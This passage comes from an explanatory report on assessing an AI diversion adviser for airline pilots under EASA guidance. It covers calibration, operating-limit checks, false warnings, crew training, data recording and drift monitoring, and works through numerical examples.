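The crews without an adviser are essential for deciding whether the gains in ordinary use outweigh the losses when the adviser fails. Suppose, hypothetically, that crews alone choose an unsuitable airport in 4% of diversions. With right advice they do so in 1%, and with wrong advice in 60%. If the adviser is wrong in a share e of diversions, it does more good than harm as long as:

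1% × (1 − e) + 60% × e < 4%

This holds when e is below about 5.1%. If a better display reduced the 60% to 40%, the adviser could be wrong in up to 7.7% of diversions before crews would be better off without it. The company can improve the result by making the adviser more accurate or by helping crews catch its errors, and the formula shows how much each would contribute.

The calculation assumes that crews without an adviser do equally well in every diversion, but the situations that mislead the adviser may also be difficult for people. These crews should therefore fly the same scenarios as the crews who receive wrong advice. If they also choose Arden, the old weather report has misled them as well as the adviser, and the remedy is a newer report.

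## Monitoring confidence, operating limits and drift in service

A simulator trial tests one version of the adviser in diversions the experimenters chose. In service, airlines will use the adviser at airports and in weather that nobody tested, its data feeds will sometimes fail, and crews will get used to it. EASA's 2024 concept paper has eight further objectives that matter at this stage. The examples in the last column are illustrative.

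| Objective | What has to work | On the diversion page |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-04 | The system can indicate its confidence in an output, based on measurements or an estimate of uncertainty | "Arden: 90%" |
| EXP-05 | It checks that its inputs are within the limits for which the company guarantees its performance | Checks on airport elevation, temperature and the age of the weather report |
| EXP-06 | It checks that its outputs are within specified performance limits | A separate program rejects any runway under 1,800 metres |
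| EXP-07 | It checks that its confidence is high enough for operational use | The page withholds a ranking below a set confidence |
| EXP-08 | The results of these three checks go into the recorded data | The log shows which check failed, and when |
| EXP-09 | Records can explain afterwards what the system and its user did, and people can retrieve them | The log includes the page as the crew saw it |
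| EXP-18 | Training and instructions include procedures for what the checks may report | A drill for "Ranking withdrawn" |
| EXP-19 | The crew learns of unsafe operating conditions in time to act | The warning appears before the crew chooses an airport |

### Whether 90% means 90%

A system is *calibrated* if its confidence figures match how often it is right. Of all the recommendations it gives with 90% confidence, about 90% should be right. Engineers often summarise the mismatch as the *expected calibration error*. They sort the outputs into groups with similar confidence, find the gap in each group, and average the gaps according to the size of the groups:

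Expected calibration error = sum over all groups of (outputs in the group ÷ all outputs) × |share right − average confidence|

Suppose a company tests its adviser on 300 diversions for which experienced pilots have agreed the right answers.

| Confidence | Outputs | Right | Share right | Gap | Contribution to the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 200 | 160 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 200/300 × 0.10 = 0.067 |
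| 0.6 | 100 | 60 | 0.60 | 0 | 100/300 × 0 = 0 |

The error is about 0.067, and all of it comes from the high-confidence group. A pilot who trusts the stated 90% would expect 20 wrong recommendations among those 200, but there are 40. The single figure does not show that the adviser was overconfident, because it would be the same if the adviser had been right all 200 times, which would be much less dangerous. The company should therefore report each group separately and state whether the adviser was overconfident or underconfident.

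It should also report the uncertainty in each share. With 160 right out of 200, the true share is probably between 74% and 85%, so the overconfidence is real. With 60 out of 100, the true share could be from about 50% to 69%, so the perfect match in that group may be partly luck.

A well-calibrated confidence figure can still be useless. An adviser that displayed 73% beside every recommendation would have a calibration error of almost zero on these 300 diversions, because it was right in 220 of them, but the figure would never help a pilot tell good advice from bad. A threshold that withheld every recommendation below 0.8 would stop 40 of the 80 wrong ones, along with 60 right ones, and the other 40 wrong ones would still appear, labelled "90%".

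Calibration is harder to measure in service because a crew that diverts to Arden never finds out how diverting to Brook would have turned out. Engineers can still check the parts of the advice that can be compared with what happened on the flight. If the page gives a range that should contain the fuel on landing nine times out of ten, they can count how often it does. The adviser could also make the same prediction on ordinary flights without showing it to the crew, which would give the company thousands of results to check instead of a few dozen.

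### Confidence outside the operating limits

Calibration results apply only to conditions like those in the test. An AI component's *operational design domain* (ODD) is EASA's term for the range of conditions in which the component should work at its guaranteed performance. The *operational domain* is the set of operating conditions for the whole system. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, the ODD has to be more detailed than the operational domain because engineers also use it to check whether the training data represent the conditions the component will meet.

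Outside the ODD, a confidence figure can rise just when it ought to fall. Suppose a simple model judges whether a runway is suitable from its length L in metres:

Confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s)), where s = (L − 1,800) ÷ 300

All the runways in the model's training data were 3,000 metres or shorter. The formula gives a confidence of 88% for a runway of 2,400 metres, 98% for 3,000 metres and 99.8% for 3,600 metres, so confidence is highest for the runway outside the training range. But a runway may be that long because the airport is high and hot, and aircraft touch down faster in thin air and need more distance to stop. The model has no input for elevation, so it cannot lower its confidence to account for this.

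EASA distinguishes two sources of uncertainty. *Aleatory* uncertainty is randomness in the data, such as sensor noise. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, for instance when the training data did not cover the whole operational design domain. A model can learn from examples how noisy its inputs usually are, but it has no examples of what its training left out. The check on operating limits should therefore be separate from the confidence calculation.

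That check has to cover more than the physical values. In the constructed diversion example, Arden's reported crosswind of 6 knots is well within any reasonable limit, but the report is old. The monitor can catch this only if the ODD includes a maximum age for weather reports and the monitor compares the report's time with a clock that does not depend on the weather feed.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

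For an adviser that works with numbers and categories, the simplest method is to set a minimum and a maximum for each input, which EASA considers relatively easy. But EXP-05 also covers the distribution of the inputs, because a combination of values can be unusual even when each value is normal on its own.

Suppose the training data include airports up to 6,000 feet and temperatures from −20 to 40°C, but no airport at 6,000 feet was warmer than 20°C. An airport at 6,000 feet and 38°C would pass a separate check on each range, but engineers can catch it by measuring its distance from the nearest training example. Here the nearest example is at 6,000 feet and 20°C, so the distance is 18 degrees out of a range of 60, or 0.30. If most training examples have a neighbour within 0.02, the new case is clearly unfamiliar.

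Images are much harder to check because nobody can specify a permitted range for every combination of pixels. EASA suggests using an *out-of-distribution discriminator*, a component that separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. The discriminator can also make mistakes, so the company has to test it on unfamiliar images not used to build it.

None of these methods helps if the engineers left out a condition that matters. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework* points out that a description of the operating conditions is complete only if it omits nothing relevant to safety. If the engineers forgot to list standing water on the runway, the monitor will always treat a flooded runway as within limits.

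The company also has to decide what the page does after a check fails. EASA expects the whole system to remain safe even when the AI component cannot do its job, and suggests using a conventional backup. For a diversion adviser, that could be an unranked table of airports. If only Calder is outside the limits, the page should list it as "Not assessed: elevation" rather than omit it, because it might be the best option.

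### What false warnings cost the crew

A more sensitive monitor catches more unfamiliar cases but also gives more false warnings. Suppose crews use the adviser 1,000 times and 10 of those uses are outside its operating limits.

| | Sensitive monitor | Less sensitive monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine cases caught | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| False warnings in the other 990 uses | 50 (about 5%) | 10 (about 1%) |
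| Share of warnings that are genuine | 9 of 59 (15%) | 7 of 17 (41%) |

If every warning removes the ranking, each false one sends the crew back to comparing airports unaided, which takes 12 to 15 minutes by Kirwan's estimate. With fifty false warnings, crews would spend roughly ten hours in total on this, all of it during diversions. False warnings may also do lasting damage to pilots' trust in the monitor, since pilots who learn that about five warnings in six are false have good reason to ignore the next one. The less sensitive monitor avoids much of this but misses three unfamiliar cases instead of one.

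The company can reduce this trade-off by matching the response to the problem. An old weather report might need only a mark beside the airport, but if a check on fuel or landing distance fails, the system should withdraw the recommendation. The message should also state what the crew should disregard. EASA wants users to be told what went wrong, why, and how it affects the output, for example "Weather feed lost at 09:40. Ranking withdrawn." It also wants the colours and sounds of such alerts to fit the rest of the flight deck, where red has a reserved meaning. An adviser should not add another loud alert during an emergency unless the crew has to act on it.

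EASA also mentions an off switch as a possible safeguard against wrong outputs distracting the user. It is a sensible last resort, but using it also removes useful warnings. If crews regularly switch the adviser off, the airline should treat that as a fault to investigate.

### Training pilots to interpret and reject advice

Pilots need to learn before a flight what each message means and what to do next. A company could meet EXP-18 for the diversion adviser with procedures like these:

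| Message | What it means | What the crew does |
|---|---|---|
| "Calder not assessed: elevation" | The adviser cannot judge Calder, which may still be the best choice | Assesses Calder from the charts |
| "Ranking withdrawn: weather feed lost" | There is no recommendation | Gets the weather by radio and compares the airports |
| "Confidence 60%" | About four in ten such recommendations are wrong | Compares the first two airports before choosing |

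Pilots also need to know what the absence of a message means. A confidence level of 90% does not account for factors that the adviser leaves out, such as traffic, and does not prove that its data are current. In *Training Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence (AI) Teaming in Aviation*, Ziakkas, Sarikaya and Henneberry (2026) argue that pilots must learn to interpret confidence levels, the origin of the data and the conditions in which a recommendation is valid. They expect pilots who do not learn this either to defer to the system uncritically or to dismiss it altogether.

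Pilots probably need practice as well as this knowledge, since a general warning did not stop them from overlooking the traffic at Hanover. Ziakkas and colleagues propose simulator scenarios in which the AI behaves ambiguously and no answer is clearly right. Pilots would learn to say aloud that they are unsure, describe how the output differs from what they expected, and use a set method to check or challenge it. The debriefing would cover both what the crew did well and its errors.

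This is a reasonable proposal, but the paper is conceptual and reports no trial of such training. Scenarios without a right answer also have a practical drawback, because an instructor can't score whether the crew rejected bad advice. A session should include some with known answers as well:

1. Several diversions with sound advice, so that crews do not learn to reject everything.
2. One with wrong advice and no warning, such as a recommended airport with heavy traffic.
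3. One with a false warning, where the ranking is in fact sound.
4. One outside the adviser's limits, where the crew has to find an airport without it.

Crews shouldn't know the order. Afterwards, the instructor can ask what first made them suspicious, or what they could have checked, and then show them the adviser's inputs. Airlines would have to repeat the exercise with new errors, because a crew that has seen the Hanover problem will look for traffic next time, but not necessarily for standing water.

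The fourth diversion also preserves crews' skill at comparing airports unaided, which the adviser could erode. Crews will need that skill most when the adviser has just withdrawn its ranking. EASA asks applicants to assess the risk that users will lose skills, and to reduce it through training. It also warns that people who rely heavily on AI may forget to look up information because they believe the system "has it covered". EASA would extend AI training to instructors and examiners too, who otherwise could not tell whether a crew's challenge to the adviser was well reasoned or just lucky.

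### Records for the airline, the designer and the investigator

EASA lists three uses for recorded data, and each needs something different from the same diversion.

| User | Purpose | What they need about the diversion to Arden |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | To monitor whether its crews use the adviser safely | The advice, the crew's choice, the time they took and whether they opened the details, for many flights |
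| Designer | To find departures from the expected behaviour and shifts in the inputs | Every input with its source and age, the software version, the confidence figure and the results of the checks |
| Accident investigator | To reconstruct what happened, in order, and prevent a repetition | All of this, together with what the screen showed and what the pilots said |

The airline can collect its data through flight data monitoring, the routine analysis of recorded flights that operators of some large aeroplanes must already carry out. The airline and the designer don't need a crash-protected recorder for these purposes, but the investigator does. EASA wants that recorder's memory to survive a long time without power and to be easy enough to find after an accident. Recording should start no later than the adviser does and continue while it operates. One recording system can serve more than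 one purpose, and EASA often prefers a dedicated recorder to one inside the AI system.

A log that held only the recommendation and the crew's choice would make the diversion to Arden look like a success, because the crew accepted the advice. To find the error, someone has to compare the 6-knot crosswind in the log with the wind the airport measured at the time. The designer therefore needs a routine way to combine the adviser's records with later information about the weather, runway and fuel.

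Pilots also have to trust the people who hold the data. The European Cockpit Association, quoted by Halldale, wants operational data from pilots protected from punitive use and commercial exploitation, and used only with pilots' collective consent. The association has an interest in this, but punitive use would also distort the data. Captains who feared having to justify rejecting advice might accept it despite their doubts, and the airline's figures would then overstate how good the advice was.

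### What should reopen the assessment

Under EASA's current proposal, a certified adviser could not learn during operation. According to EASA's statements in Halldale, developers would retrain models offline and release updates through a controlled, documented process. *The Role of Safety Management Systems* (Ziakkas, Bokas and Henneberry, 2026) links *drift*, the gradual loss of performance, to systems that keep adapting. A fixed model can also drift because the airports, data sources and crews around it change.

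EASA wants the applicant to define in advance what it will measure, the target values, the thresholds for action and the length of each evaluation period. The designer then uses data from service to update the original safety analysis. Existing airworthiness rules already require designers to investigate problems in service and report potentially unsafe conditions, and the authority can order a correction through an airworthiness directive.

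A model update should reopen the assessment. The company needs to compare the old and new rankings and repeat the calibration and operating-limit tests. If the rankings have changed in ways that pilots would not predict, it also needs to repeat at least part of the simulator trial. EASA has not settled how to classify model updates, and notes that AI may require new criteria.

A new route network can matter just as much, even if the software stays the same. Suppose the adviser is right in 95% of diversions involving low-elevation airports and 80% of those involving high-elevation ones. If an airline's new routes raise the high-elevation share of diversions from 1% to 15%, the overall error rate rises from 5.15% to 7.25%, or about 40% more errors. Every input may still be within the limits, in which case no warning would appear on any flight. To detect the shift, someone would have to compare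 the year's diversions with the original assumptions.

Ziakkas and colleagues suggest monitoring how often crews override the AI, how often the two disagree, and whether confidence figures look unusual, as early warnings for an airline's safety management system (its formal process for finding and controlling risks). They supply no data or thresholds. The override rate is worth tracking but easy to misread. Suppose an airline has 200 diversions a year and crews reject 24 recommendations in the first year but only 8 in the third. The adviser may have improved, the diversions may have been easier, or the crews may have stopped checking. The airline can test the first two explanations by having experienced pilots review a sample of the recommendations. To test the third, it has to give crews wrong advice in a simulator again.

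The evaluation period also has to be long enough to distinguish a real change from chance. A fall from 24 rejections to 8 is unlikely to be chance, but a fall from 24 to 16 easily could be, and monthly counts of one or two are too small to show much. An airline with few diversions may have to pool its data with others that use the same version. A single serious event should reopen the assessment at once, whatever the annual rate.

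### Questions for an assessor

EASA's September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific authorities suggests topics that they can raise with applicants, including what a system should not be used for and how the company will detect drift. For the diversion adviser, an assessor could ask:

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| In what conditions should crews not use the adviser? | A list of limits for each input and for risky combinations, with the fallback for each |
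| When it displays 90%, how often is it right? | Counts for each confidence group on diversions that the developers did not use for training, with separate results for unusual conditions |
| Does it detect old or unfamiliar data? | Tests just inside and just outside each limit, and with strange combinations of ordinary values |
| How many warnings will crews see, and how many will be false? | Rates from replayed flights, and simulator results showing how crews respond |
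| Can crews reject wrong advice when no warning appears, and manage without the adviser? | Results from simulator sessions with planted errors, repeated after crews have used the adviser in service |
| Can an investigator reconstruct what the crew saw? | A reconstruction from the log alone, compared with a video of the screen |
| Which changes will reopen the assessment, and who decides? | Written thresholds and evaluation periods, a named person with authority to withdraw the adviser, and a trial run of the process |
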